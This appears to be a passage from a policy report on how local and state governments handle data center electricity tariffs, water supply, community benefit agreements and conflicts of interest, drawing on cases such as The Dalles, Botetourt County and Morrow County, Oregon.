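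Another gap concerned the electricity itself. Ohio customers can choose their own supplier, and the utility must supply anyone who does not. If a large data center suddenly returned to that default service, it could raise the price for households. In August 2026, PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio to require 180 days' notice from such data centers, buy their power separately and charge them the full cost. Because Ohio had a published rule, the commission could close the gap for every data center customer at once, whereas it might have had to renegotiate special contracts one by one.

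A state tariff can do little about regional prices. PJM runs an auction that pays power plants to be available in future years, and higher demand forecasts raise what everyone pays. Prisco attributes a 20 percent rise in New Jersey household bills in 2025 to data center demand in PJM, and a minimum payment for wires in Columbus would not have prevented that rise.

Some critics consider the tariff unfair as well as incomplete. The manufacturers' association has asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn it, arguing in *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) that it discriminates against customers who use a lot of power. The consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff in March 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The manufacturers' objection has some merit, because a half-used 300-megawatt steel mill would leave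 the same wires idle as a half-used data center. The state could address the objection by applying the same terms to every new customer above 25 megawatts, whereas striking down the tariff would leave the costs with everyone else.

### Do they fit unusual projects?

The complaint that tariffs fit unusual projects badly is strongest for a data center that can reduce its demand. Suppose the invented campus needs 180 megawatts at all times and can shut off the other 120 whenever the grid is busy. The utility might need to build for only 180 megawatts. With an 85 percent minimum on the full 300, the campus would pay for 255 megawatts, including capacity that nobody had to build. If the same minimum applied only to the 180 it always needs, it would pay for 153. FERC's order to develop services for flexible customers is aimed at cases like this, and a tariff can include such an option without becoming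 a private deal.

Some projects are too large for standard terms, such as a tariff written for 25-megawatt data centers. The Ohio campus is part of a SoftBank plan that includes about 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants and new 765-kilovolt lines. PJM plans to study the project under a separate procedure, the state agreement approach (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*).

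Most campuses are not like that, and a developer that calls its project unusual may simply want a lower minimum. The rule also saves work. Developers requested studies for 36 sites in Ohio, and 36 proceedings as long as Louisiana's would have overwhelmed the commission. A state with many applicants should make the tariff the default and allow a special contract only when the developer can identify a physical difference, such as its own power plant or demand it can switch off.

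The commission can then require that other customers end up no worse off than under the tariff. To let outsiders check, it should publish the contract's length, minimum payment, exit fee and guarantee, and hold a contested case even if the utility says nobody else will pay. The developer could still keep its server designs secret. Such a review might take about ten months, as Louisiana's did, but a campus that has to wait several years for new lines or power plants can often go through it without opening later.

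## Negotiating water and community benefits

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and many operators evaporate water to remove it. The developer therefore needs a water supply as well as a grid connection. Cities and counties often own the local water system, so they usually have more say over water than over electricity.

### How cooling uses water

In an evaporative cooling system, water carries heat from the building to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and removes the heat. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that data centers evaporate 70 to 90 percent of the water they take. Homes evaporate 5 to 15 percent and return most of the rest through the sewer.

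Suppose the invented 300-megawatt campus uses one liter of water for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At full power, it would need:

300,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 1 liter = 7.2 million liters, or about 1.9 million gallons a day.

The industry's usual ratio counts only the electricity that goes to the computers. If the computers use 180 of the campus's 300 megawatts, the ratio would be about 1.7 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is near the top of the range for hyperscale sites (0.09 to 1.80) but below the range for traditional evaporative systems (1.99 to 4.00).

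The Dalles, Oregon, has about 16,200 residents and several Google data centers. OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026) reports that Google used nearly 550 million gallons there in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's water. The whole city therefore used about 3.8 million gallons a day, and the invented campus would need half as much.

A daily average still understates the capacity a data center needs, because pumps, pipes and treatment plants must handle demand on the hottest day of the year. Most customers of a public water system use 1.5 to 2.5 times their daily average on their peak day, while data centers use from 3 to more than 30 times theirs. Microsoft asked for 700,000 gallons on a peak day at a Wisconsin site that would average only 23,000 gallons a day. An official who saw only the yearly total of about 8 million gallons would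 have underestimated the capacity the site needed.

If the invented campus averaged 1.9 million gallons a day and needed three times that on its peak day, it would take 5.7 million. A full reservoir would not help if the treatment plant could process only 4 million. Newton County, Georgia, could not supply a data center that wanted 6 million gallons a day, and Lebanon, Indiana, will not be able to deliver the full 8 million that Meta needs until 2031. Meta's campus there has a closed-loop system, which recirculates the water that cools the servers. An operator may still evaporate other water to cool such a loop, though officials sometimes take "closed-loop" as a promise of low water use.

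Dry cooling uses fans and outside air, and almost no water. It uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot afternoons when the grid is also under strain. Evaporative cooling needs 25 to 35 percent less peak power than dry cooling. If dry coolers at the invented campus drew 100 megawatts on the hottest afternoon, evaporative ones would draw 65 to 75. The developer could use most of the difference to run more computers, which is valuable when a larger grid connection is years away. Power plants use water too, so dry cooling moves some of the water use from the campus to the plants that supply it.

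In a 24-month trial at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a hybrid cooling system halved a data center's water use without reducing its energy efficiency. Amazon cools with recycled water at 24 data center locations. This saves drinking water but requires a nearby wastewater plant with enough recycled water to sell.

### The Dalles, Oregon

Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006. In 2021 it wanted to add two more buildings, and city officials signed a nondisclosure agreement that barred them from revealing how much water the new buildings would use (OPB, 2021). That September, Mike Rogoway of *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water Google had used in 2020. The city refused to tell him, calling the figure a trade secret.

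The county's district attorney ordered the city to release it. Instead, the city sued Rogoway and his newspaper. Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills, according to *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which represented the newspaper. That removed one of the main reasons for a small city to drop a weak case.

While the lawsuit was under way, the city council voted unanimously to supply water to the new buildings. Google would spend $28.5 million to expand the water system by 5 million gallons a day and leave some of that capacity for other customers. Data Center Dynamics' *The Dalles City Council passes controversial Google data center water deal* notes that nobody had told the public how much. Google had also paid for the three studies that staff presented to the council, according to Ehrlich's *The Dalles'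 mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (2026).

Google then changed its mind about secrecy, which Mayor Richard Mays said was why the city backed down, Courthouse News reported. The two sides settled in December 2022. Under the terms in Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), the city had to release Google's yearly water-use totals for 2012 to 2021, provide later totals on request, and pay $53,173 toward the newspaper's legal costs. Neither side admitted fault, and the city may still claim that finer data, such as individual meter readings, are trade secrets. No judge ruled on whether a data center's water use can be a trade secret.

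Google used 355 million gallons of water in The Dalles in 2021, 29 percent of the city's water, and its use had tripled since 2017, according to WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. The company said it would no longer treat water use at any of its American sites as a trade secret. But when Fortune published *Is Google a bad neighbor?*, the city still would not disclose how much water it had promised Google for the future.

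The secrecy has hurt the city in a later dispute. The Dalles now wants 150 acres of national forest to triple the size of its reservoir. Mays says Google "is really not a factor", according to OPB's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). The city has planned a larger reservoir since 1991, which gives his claim some support. But in 2020 the city told federal officials that its existing storage would be enough for at least ten more years. Between 2012 and 2024, its population grew by 12 percent and Google's water use by 316 percent. Dave Anderson, the city's retired public works director, recalled that officials had been open about "everything except that water quantity number", according to WaterWatch's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute*. He now complains of false rumors, which are harder to refute because the city went to court to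 hide the figure.

The 2021 deal may have been good, because Google paid for 5 million gallons a day of capacity and used about 1.5 million a day in 2025. But residents could not judge the deal when the council voted.

Local geography matters as much as the size of the data center. Akinade and colleagues cite a model in which a 250-megawatt data center would barely affect the Columbia River at The Dalles, even in a drought, because the river is so large. But the city gets roughly 80 percent of its water from the Dog River, a small stream on Mount Hood. The City of Hillsboro (2026) reported that data centers in Hillsboro, a larger Oregon city, used 111 million gallons in 2025, only 1.76 percent of total demand. A county should compare a project's water use with the supply of the system that would serve it.

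### Botetourt County, Virginia

Google paid $14 million for 312 acres in Botetourt County, and in September 2025 the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply the site. The Roanoke Rambler, a local news outlet, asked for the contracts and sued after the authority blacked out the amounts of water. The authority said that the amounts were proprietary and that it had signed an NDA.

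A circuit court judge repeatedly ruled for the Rambler, and in early 2026 the authority released the figures, WVTF reported. Google's data center would use between 2 million and 8 million gallons a day. The upper figure is about twice what all of The Dalles uses, including Google. A water system that can easily supply 2 million gallons a day may need a new treatment plant to supply 8 million.

Mike McEvoy, the authority's director, said companies had almost always stopped caring about confidentiality once they announced a project, and that Google was the first to maintain it afterward. The *Rambler* won much faster than *The Oregonian*, but in both places officials approved the water supply before the public knew its size.

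### Amazon and the groundwater of eastern Oregon

A water agreement also has to cover the water that leaves the site. In the Lower Umatilla Basin, a farming region of about 45,000 people, state health officials have found unsafe levels of nitrate in at least 634 household wells. Nitrate harms infants, and long-term exposure can lead to cancer and thyroid disease.

Residents alleged that more than a dozen Amazon data centers had contributed to the pollution, violating state law and the federal Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, according to Law360's *Amazon To Pay $20.5M To Settle Oregon Data Center RCRA Claims* (2026). The Port of Morrow, an industrial park, collects wastewater from food processors and data centers and sends it to farms, which spread it on their fields. Some of the water Amazon uses for cooling already contains nitrate. Evaporation leaves the nitrate behind, so if 80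 percent of the water evaporates, the nitrate in the rest is five times as concentrated.

On March 31, 2026, the residents' lawyers announced that Amazon would pay $20.5 million to settle their claims. The company admitted nothing, and its spokesperson said the area had groundwater problems "long before we opened our data centers" (Baumhardt, 2026, *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution*). As of early December, the settlement had only preliminary approval, and the court had not decided whether the claims were true. A hearing on final approval is set for January 12, 2027 (McNamara, 2026, *Amazon Will Pay $20.5 Million Over Claims Data Centers Polluted Eastern Oregon*).

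Amazon's defense is partly plausible. Evaporation concentrates nitrate but does not create any, and Oregon's environmental agency attributes most of the pollution to irrigated farms and livestock, according to OPB's *Lamb Weston latest to settle in NE Oregon groundwater pollution case* (2026). But a data center can worsen a bad disposal system even if it is not the main polluter.

The settlement money will go toward water systems and private wells. Lawyers usually receive 25 to 30 percent of such settlements, which would leave about $15 million. At the $24,000 one couple was told a deeper well would cost, that would pay for about 625 wells, slightly fewer than the number known to be unsafe. Two other companies have since settled, bringing the total to $51.7 million. A county could avoid such a dispute by requiring the operator to test and treat its wastewater before anyone spreads it on land.

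### Fixed limits or negotiated terms

Officials can write water requirements that apply to every project or negotiate terms for each one. Tucson, which refused to annex the Project Blue data center site, has rules for large water users, and Florida's SB 484 of 2026 puts requirements into state law. A city's rules for its water customers don't reach a developer outside the city who drills wells or switches to air cooling, as Project Blue's developer did. A state can write requirements that cover both wells and city water.

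Southern Nevada has a stricter rule that bans evaporative cooling in new developments. The ban makes sense in a desert, but beside a large river it would force a campus to use more electricity to save water that isn't scarce. The water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, has a more flexible rule that requires future projects to show they have technology to reduce their peak water use.

A limit on gallons per peak day would suit most counties better than a ban, because the developer could choose the cooling system. It is also better than a limit on liters per kilowatt-hour because, as Akinade and colleagues point out, an operator can improve that ratio by running more computing at the same site while its total water use rises.

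Negotiated terms vary far more. The agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, caps water use at 20,000 gallons a day, about 1 percent of what the hypothetical campus would use. Officials in Festus, Missouri, signed an agreement that left most of the details to a later plan. In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer will pay for a system that can deliver up to 5.3 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for cooling. Once the system is running, the developer's drinking water limit will fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000. No general ordinance would have produced that arrangement, which depends on a particular wastewater supply.

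A county can combine rules with discretionary review. Staff could approve any campus whose peak-day water use stays below a published share of the water system's spare capacity. A developer who wants more would have to negotiate and pay for the expansion. The spare capacity should exclude water already promised to approved projects.

### What community benefits agreements contain

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises payments or other benefits to the host community. It binds only the parties who sign it, whereas an ordinance covers every project of a given type. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* says that officials can negotiate such a contract with fewer opportunities for public comment. The federation's researchers had to file public records requests to get some of the contracts.

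*Before Breaking Ground*, a larger review by the Federation of American Scientists, covers ten agreements and 42 local ordinances and ballot measures from 24 states. Local governments passed or scheduled 33 of the 42 measures in 2026. Of the 42, 23 were zoning ordinances, many of which replaced by-right approval with a special permit, and 14 were pauses. Noise, water and household electricity rates were the most common concerns.

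Only Lancaster's contract is titled a community benefits agreement. The others have names such as "development agreement", but the reviewers included them because they serve a similar purpose. The table gives the main financial terms and one notable provision on enforcement. The St. Louis terms appear unfinished.

| Place | Developer's payments | Local tax relief in the agreement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
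| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | None | A letter of credit guarantees the money |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | Estimated $529 million | City can suspend or end the deal after 60 days |
| Pima County, Arizona | Projections only, at the developer's discretion | None | County cannot ask a court to order performance |
| Marysville, Ohio | About $1.2 million a year | No real property tax on each new building for 15 years | City can recover up to three years of taxes if the site closes |
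| DeKalb, Illinois | No cash contribution listed | Half of the city electricity tax for 20 years | Damages or a court order to perform |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75 to 100 percent of personal property tax over 25 years | Mediation before any lawsuit |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None | Set payments if jobs or tax revenue fall short |
| El Paso, Texas | Part of a road project | Up to $550 million, including the county's share | City can reduce or end the tax relief |
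| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75 percent of most personal property tax for at least 15 years | Extra payments if jobs or wages fall short |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million | None | Damages after 60 days; binds later owners |

Personal property here mostly means the servers and other equipment, which can be worth more than the buildings.

The reviewers' own entries show binding job requirements in two of the agreements, although the reviewers conclude that none has any. El Paso can cut the developer's tax relief if the developer employs fewer than 50 people, and Warrenton's developer owes more if it creates fewer than 70 jobs, though 70 is a small number for a project of that size.

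The agreements are weaker on the effects that neighbors notice. Six mention water use and five mention noise, but only the Festus and Frederick agreements give a noise limit in decibels. Lancaster's detailed noise section sets no decibel limit and allows only one complaint every two years. The Festus agreement does not require the developer to report its water or electricity use, so the city may not know whether that use matches the developer's predictions. Many agreements let the developer transfer its obligations to an affiliate without the government's consent.

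A contract can also restrict the government. Later DeKalb ordinances will not apply to the project there unless the developer agrees. Frederick County gave up some of its future discretion in exchange for the $110 million. The developer can seek damages if the county changes its zoning in a way that makes the project harder to build.

Nobody yet knows how well these agreements will work in the long run. Several people the reviewers interviewed, including officials, could not name a data center that had closed, so terms about abandoned sites are untested. Contracts that secure money in advance, such as Lancaster's, depend least on what a court or a bankrupt developer does twenty years from now.

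### Payments against tax relief

A payment looks generous until someone compares it with the taxes that the developer will not pay. In Cedar Rapids, the reviewers report, the project could generate up to $1 billion in property taxes over 20 years, and the city agreed to return an estimated $529 million. The developer will pay $18 million into a community fund:

$18 million ÷ $529 million = 3.4 percent.

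The developer contributes about three cents for each dollar of property tax it gets back. The city would also return 75 percent of a fee it collects through the electric utility, which would further lower the ratio of contributions to refunds.

The deal may still have been worthwhile, because the developer might have gone elsewhere without the rebate. If the site generates the full $1 billion, local governments keep $471 million plus the $18 million, or $489 million. Without the rebate, they would collect $1 billion if the developer came anyway and nothing if it went elsewhere. The rebate therefore pays off only if the chance of the developer coming anyway was below about 49 percent. This calculation ignores the timing of the payments and the cost of serving the site. A city rarely knows that probability, and the developer has a strong incentive to make it sound low.

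The Dalles also combined a water deal with a tax deal. Google signed an agreement for large tax breaks the day after the council approved the $28.5 million water agreement, and Mays called the two "closely related". Residents have to consider both agreements to know what they gained.

A fixed payment can also fall behind the value of the tax relief. If a campus turns out to be worth twice what officials expected, the tax relief doubles in value but the community fund stays at $18 million. A payment set as a share of the tax otherwise due, like the 25 percent in Warrenton, rises with the value of the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends that governments grant tax relief only if they can reopen the terms after five years. Developers will dislike reopening the terms because their lenders want to know the tax bill, but a percentage gives them a formula for calculating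 it and still protects the county.

### When to publish a schedule

St. Louis's proposed payment of $30 per square foot could easily become a published schedule. The hypothetical campus, with 1.5 million square feet, would owe $45 million. A charge per megawatt would be better because floor area does not limit power use. At $150,000 per megawatt, the campus would owe the same amount, and more if it later expanded its power supply.

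Like other rules, a published schedule of payments works best when a government expects several similar projects and knows what each one will cost it. It also helps a county with no experienced negotiator, and it gives officials less opportunity to accept a lower payment in exchange for a favor.

The cost of supplying water varies widely between projects. Google's $28.5 million for 5 million gallons a day works out to $5.70 per gallon of daily capacity. At that rate, the invented campus would pay about $32 million for its peak-day supply. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, however, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to an upgrade of more than $100 million, or over $80 per gallon requested, although other customers may use part of it. A county that copied Google's rate could lose tens of millions of dollars if its own costs were closer to Port Washington's. It should publish a price only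 for capacity that its engineers have already costed, and negotiate when a project needs a new plant or pipeline. The engineers' figures would also help the county defend the charge in court.

A county can rarely require payments for parks or schools as a condition of approval. It has more freedom when it offers tax relief, because it can refuse the relief without refusing the permit. For example, it could announce that it will never waive more than half of the taxes due.

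Competition between counties could make such a limit hard to keep, but a state could set the same limit for all of them. Developers would then choose among counties based on land, power and water, though they could still choose another state.

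## Preventing corruption and conflicts of interest

When a county negotiates over taxes, land or a permit, a single vote can be worth far more to the developer than the official casting it will ever earn from the job. Suppose the invented county's five-member board is split 2 to 2 on the 300-megawatt campus, the developer's next-best site would cost $40 million more, and the part-time board post pays $15,000 a year. The fifth member's vote is then worth up to $40 million to the developer, more than 2,600 times the member's annual salary.

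This can cause trouble even if the developer offers no bribe. The fifth member might own farmland beside the site, or a share in a firm that hopes to lay its cables. A private stake like this in a public decision is a conflict of interest, even if the member would have voted the same way without it.

### Klitgaard's formula

The economist Robert Klitgaard, in *Controlling Corruption* (1988), summed up the conditions for corruption in a formula:

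Corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability

Nobody can measure these terms well enough to add them up, so the formula serves as a checklist. Officials can sell a decision more easily if the applicant cannot get it anywhere else, if the officials are free to approve or refuse, and if they are unlikely to be caught and punished. In siting, a county's monopoly power grows as the developer commits money to one site. A board that judges whether a campus is "compatible with its surroundings" has much more discretion than staff who check a 200-foot distance requirement.

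Research on permits and land sales supports the formula, though most of the evidence comes from poorer countries. *Deals and Delays* (Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers, 2016) used surveys of firms to test the old argument that bribes speed up a slow bureaucracy. Firms that faced demands for bribes waited about 1.5 times as long as other firms for construction permits, operating licenses and electrical connections. Officials may be creating delays so that they can take bribes to end them, although a badly run office could simply be both slow and corrupt.

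*Busting the "Princelings"* (Chen and Kung, 2019) examined more than a million land sales in China, where local governments are the only sellers. Firms with ties to the country's top leaders paid 55 to 60 percent less than other buyers. The central government held officials more accountable by sending inspectors to some provinces and replacing the party secretaries of others. This reduced corruption there by roughly a third or more, even though local governments remained the only sellers.

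Fixed requirements don't help much if the person who applies them can cheat. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 800 license applicants in Delhi. The law required a driving test, but examiners failed many applicants regardless of how well they drove, and people who paid an agent could avoid the test. A county inspector who can find fault with any noise study has similar power, unless the developer can ask an independent engineer to repeat the measurement.

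None of these studies covers American zoning, but the case of José Huizar in Los Angeles fits the formula closely. Huizar represented downtown on the city council and chaired the committee that reviewed large developments, so he could delay or advance projects. He took more than $1.5 million in cash, gambling trips and other benefits, mostly from a developer who wanted to build a 77-story tower. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and tax evasion, and a judge later sentenced him to 13 years in prison. By-right apartment buildings in the same city did not need his committee's vote, so he had less to offer their developers. His case shows how much a single committee chair could charge, but not how common such bribery is.

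### Morrow County, Oregon

Morrow County has about 13,000 residents and several large Amazon data centers. A local company, Windwave Communications, supplies the data centers with fiber-optic connections. Windwave used to belong to Inland Development Corporation, a nonprofit that brought internet service to schools, hospitals and libraries.

In May 2018 Inland sold Windwave for about $2.6 million to five people, four of whom held public posts. Don Russell was a county commissioner. Jerry Healy and Marvin Padberg were commissioners of the Port of Morrow, a public body that sells industrial land, and Gary Neal was the port's general manager. The fifth buyer, Blake Lawrence, ran Windwave.

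Amazon's data centers in the county have received $245 million in property tax breaks since 2018. Three officials, Russell, Healy and Padberg, voted for tax breaks while they owned shares in Windwave, an Amazon supplier, according to Bend Bulletin's *Former Oregon officials will pay $2,000 each to settle ethics complaint* (2024). State ethics investigators found that Windwave won 14 contracts with Amazon between 2018 and 2022. They valued the contracts at $250,000 or more for each official, the ethics commission's top bracket. The officials' lawyer said he understood that figure to be revenue. Neither Amazon nor Windwave responded when *The Oregonian* asked what the contracts were worth.

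Oregon law distinguishes an actual conflict of interest from a potential one. Officials must disclose both in public, but they may still vote if the conflict is only potential. Investigators concluded that the three disclosed their stake only sometimes. Governing's *Oregon County Officials Benefited Personally from Amazon Deal* reports that commission staff counted dozens of omissions at meetings on tax breaks, sales of port land to Amazon, and Windwave's permits and leases. Healy replied that the staff had made mistakes about who attended which meetings and what was discussed. The officials' lawyer said they had repeatedly asked the commission for guidance and tried to follow it.

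Commission staff also argued that Amazon would not have built in the county without the tax breaks and land sales. They may be wrong, because it is hard to prove that a developer would have gone elsewhere. But there is a conflict of interest either way, because officials who own a supplier have a reason to want its customer to expand, and that could affect how hard they bargain.

Critics initially faced a local backlash. Melissa Lindsay, a county commissioner, asked in 2022 whether officials were profiting from the data centers. She says in Government Technology's *Oregon County Grapples With Aftermath of Data Center Dispute* that people she had considered friends turned on her. Voters recalled her and another critic, Jim Doherty, that year, though they may have had other reasons, because the county was also fighting over emergency services and polluted groundwater. State investigators got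 involved only after *The Oregonian* published its own investigation of Windwave that year.

On May 10, 2023, while those inquiries were under way, the port commission gave final approval to tax breaks worth an estimated $1 billion for five more data centers. Windwave already had a deal to provide most of the fiber for one of the five, according to Fortune's *Amazon will get $1 billion in tax breaks in Oregon* (2023). Healy and Padberg recused themselves from the vote on one set of tax breaks. For the rest, they declared a "potential" conflict and voted yes.

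The other three members of the five-member commission also voted yes, so the tax breaks would have passed without Padberg and Healy. That makes it harder to argue that the conflict changed the result, but it also means the two could have stepped aside without harming the project. Padberg lost his seat less than a week later, and Healy resigned in August.

The ethics cases ended with small penalties. A four-year time limit prevented the commission from examining the period when the officials were negotiating to buy Windwave. The port received a complaint in September 2022, about four months too late to cover the sale. Bend Bulletin's *Oregon ethics panel dismisses case against former port director* (2023) reported that the commission could consider only the last three months of Neal's employment and dismissed his case 5 to 3. The other three officials agreed in June 2024 to pay $2,000 each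 and denied wrongdoing. Commission staff had first proposed $5,000 for Healy and Padberg and $2,500 for Russell.

### The state's lawsuit over the sale

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued the five buyers on July 15, 2025, along with three directors of the nonprofit who had approved the sale. The suit is civil, and the state has not charged Amazon with anything. Rayfield alleges in the complaint, *State v. Healy, et al* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025), that the buyers paid $2.614 million for Windwave when it was worth at least $9.5 million.

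According to Rayfield, the buyers arranged the low price by controlling what the appraiser saw. They hired a valuation firm in May 2017 and gave it accounts that ended on March 31 of that year. After interviewing them, the firm assumed that Windwave's revenue would probably decline. In March 2018 it raised its estimate from $1.878 million to $2.612 million, but only because federal tax law had changed. Rayfield alleges that the buyers told the firm to ignore Windwave's full-year 2017 results.

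Eight days after the revised estimate, Healy wrote to the other buyers that their delay had already cost them $1.5 million in 2017 net profits. If that figure is right, the buyers paid less than two years' profit for the company. The nonprofit lent the buyers' side another $734,000, exactly as much as the estimate had risen.

The state alleges that some of the buyers also had inside information. Neal was helping Amazon buy land for new data centers, and he described the company's unpublished plans in closed port meetings that Healy and Padberg attended. The nonprofit's lawyers repeatedly recommended an updated valuation and a fairness opinion (an independent judgment of whether a deal is fair to the seller), but the nonprofit got neither.

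In September 2017 the buyers appointed three new directors to approve the sale, including a state legislator, Greg Smith. Russell, Neal and Lawrence then left the nonprofit's board, while Healy and Padberg stayed, though one news report says that all four officials left. The nonprofit has said that Healy and Padberg did not vote on the sale. Rayfield accuses the new directors of relying entirely on information from the buyers and of turning down the appraiser's offer to explain its work. The new directors did not profit from the sale. Smith wrote on Facebook that it had not occurred to him to wonder whether anyone was being deceitful, and that he still did not believe anyone had been.

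The defendants say they wanted to keep Windwave in local hands instead of letting a national corporation buy it. They also argue that the data center boom was "public knowledge", and that the state approved the sale in 2018 and sued long after a two-year deadline. The state replies that it sent only a letter of "no objection" after seeing incomplete information, and that the deadline does not apply to a suit in the public interest.

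The argument about public knowledge is only partly convincing. Anyone in Boardman could see data centers going up, but outsiders had no access to Windwave's 2017 profits or Amazon's unpublished land plans. Local ownership would also explain who bought the company, but not the price. But the state's 2018 letter may have given the directors some reason to think the sale was proper.

Sierra (2026) reports in *Oregon AG lawsuit over Morrow County broadband deal moves forward* that on March 3, 2026, Judge Thomas Powers refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the claims were true. He also ordered the state to make more specific allegations of gross negligence and intentional misconduct. Both sides then began preparing to exchange evidence before a trial. The state wants $6.9 million in damages or, failing that, a reversal of the sale.

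### Payments to Amazon's own managers

Corruption can also start on the company's side. Bisnow reported that Amazon accused two of its former real estate managers, Carl Nelson and Casey Kirschner, of taking millions of dollars in kickbacks for steering the company into overpriced leases and land deals with one developer in Northern Virginia.

Courts and prosecutors treated the accusation inconsistently. In April 2023 a federal judge dismissed seven of Amazon's eight claims against the two men, according to The Real Deal's *Most Amazon claims against former real estate managers tossed* (2023). Prosecutors then moved to drop related criminal cases against two other people and cancel their guilty pleas, Data Center Knowledge reported. An appeals court revived Amazon's claims in September 2025 because important facts were still disputed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Gets Its Data Center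 Kickback Claims Revived on Appeal* (2025).

The dispute ended in October 2026. *Amazon ends its six-year legal fight with former AWS managers* (Bishop and Stiffler, 2026) reported that Nelson and Kirschner apologized and acknowledged receiving personal payments tied to data center deals they had handled. Their acknowledgment does not establish whether the payments were illegal.

Klitgaard's formula applies to these managers too, since they could choose among sites and developers with their employer's money. So a county should not assume that the site a company prefers is the best one. If a manager is taking a share of the price, the company may insist on a parcel with worse roads or closer neighbors. An inflated sale price can also mislead an appraiser who later uses it to value nearby land.

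### What by-right approval would change

Kennedy's traditional case for rules includes the claim that they make corruption harder. That is probably right for land-use votes, because a board member has no vote to sell under by-right approval. But by-right approval did not protect Amazon from its own staff. Northern Virginia's counties were approving many data centers by right when Nelson and Kirschner handled their deals.

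By-right approval would have changed even less in Morrow County, because the disputed votes there were mainly about tax breaks and the sale of public land. The lawsuit concerns the sale of a private company. Without a zoning vote, the officials could still have owned Amazon's supplier while setting Amazon's taxes.

Rules can cover tax deals if the government writes them to do so. Oregon set no limit on the tax breaks local governments could grant under the program Amazon used, and its economic development agency had little role in supervising them. Amazon's 2023 package was worth about twice as much as the one The Dalles gave Google in 2021. A fixed formula would have left local officials less to negotiate. Pausing tax breaks removes the temptation more completely while the pause lasts. Oregon has paused state tax breaks for data centers, according to *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely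 to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026).

A formula would not have removed the conflict, though, because Windwave gained from Amazon's growth whatever the tax rate. Officials with such an interest might also write the formula. In the hypothetical county, a commissioner whose family owns 100 acres could help draw the map of where data centers are allowed by right. If the map raises the land's price from $10,000 to $60,000 an acre, the family gains $5 million, and there will be no later vote on a particular campus to draw attention to the gain. The county should apply its conflict rules to the drafting of an ordinance as strictly as to a vote on a permit.

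### Which safeguards would have worked

The table matches events in Morrow County with the safeguard most likely to have exposed or prevented each one.

| Event | Status | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Future buyers of Windwave hear Amazon's land plans in closed port meetings | Alleged by the state | Exclusion from those meetings; a log of contacts with Amazon |
| The appraiser works from accounts that end in March 2017 | Buyers accused of withholding later figures | An appraiser hired by someone independent, with access to all accounts |
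| Directors chosen by the buyers approve the sale | Approval reported; lack of care alleged | A fairness opinion or competing bids |
| Officials take part in Amazon decisions without disclosing their stake, 2018 to 2022 | Found by ethics investigators; officials deny wrongdoing | A public register of interests, checked before each meeting |
| Two commissioners declare a potential conflict and vote for most of the 2023 tax breaks | Reported | Mandatory recusal; published limits on tax relief |
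| The ethics commission cannot examine the 2018 purchase | Reported | A time limit that starts when someone discovers the conduct |

Disclosure works best when both officials and developers provide it. An official may forget or hide an interest, but a developer can list its local suppliers, landowners and consultants on the application, and the county's lawyer can compare that list with the officials' statements. The port would have seen Windwave's name on such a list immediately. Amazon has refused to say whether it knew it was negotiating tax breaks with its supplier's owners. The form should also cover trusts and companies, since a lawyer set up both for Nelson and Kirschner, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025).

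Requiring only disclosure still lets an official vote, as Oregon's treatment of potential conflicts did. Recusal keeps the official out of the decision, and it should cover staff negotiations and closed meetings as well as the vote. In the sale of Windwave, for example, Healy and Padberg reportedly did not vote, but if the state is right, they and the other buyers had already controlled the information the vote depended on.

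Strict recusal is difficult in a small place, where the same few people run businesses, sit on boards and own land. If three of the invented county's five board members have an interest in the campus, the other two may be too few for a valid vote. State law could let a neighboring county's board or a state hearing officer decide instead. Oregon's courts did something similar in the Windwave case, where every local judge stepped aside and Powers came from another county.

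An outside appraisal matters most when a government sells land or a publicly owned company. The appraiser should answer to someone with no stake in the sale and should see the latest accounts. The contract can also protect the seller if the estimate is too low. For example, suppose a county sells 300 acres for $3 million and keeps the right to half of any profit from a resale within five years. If the buyer resells the land for $18 million within that time, the county gets another $7.5 million. Rayfield says that such a term is not uncommon and that the Windwave buyers did not ask for one.

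Published criteria would make a favor easier to see, though they would not expose an official's hidden stake. If the county promises never to waive more than half of a project's taxes, a board that waives three quarters has to explain why. Contact logs also help by recording who met privately with the developer, when, and about what. If the county has signed an NDA, its lawyer can keep the log confidential until the developer files its first formal request, then publish it. In Morrow County, a log would have shown that Neal was dealing with Amazon but not that he planned to buy Amazon's supplier, so it would have been useful only alongside a register of interests.

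Penalties have to be large enough to matter. An official who expects to gain $250,000 and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught would need to face a penalty of $1 million before the risk outweighed the gain:

$250,000 ÷ 0.25 = $1 million.

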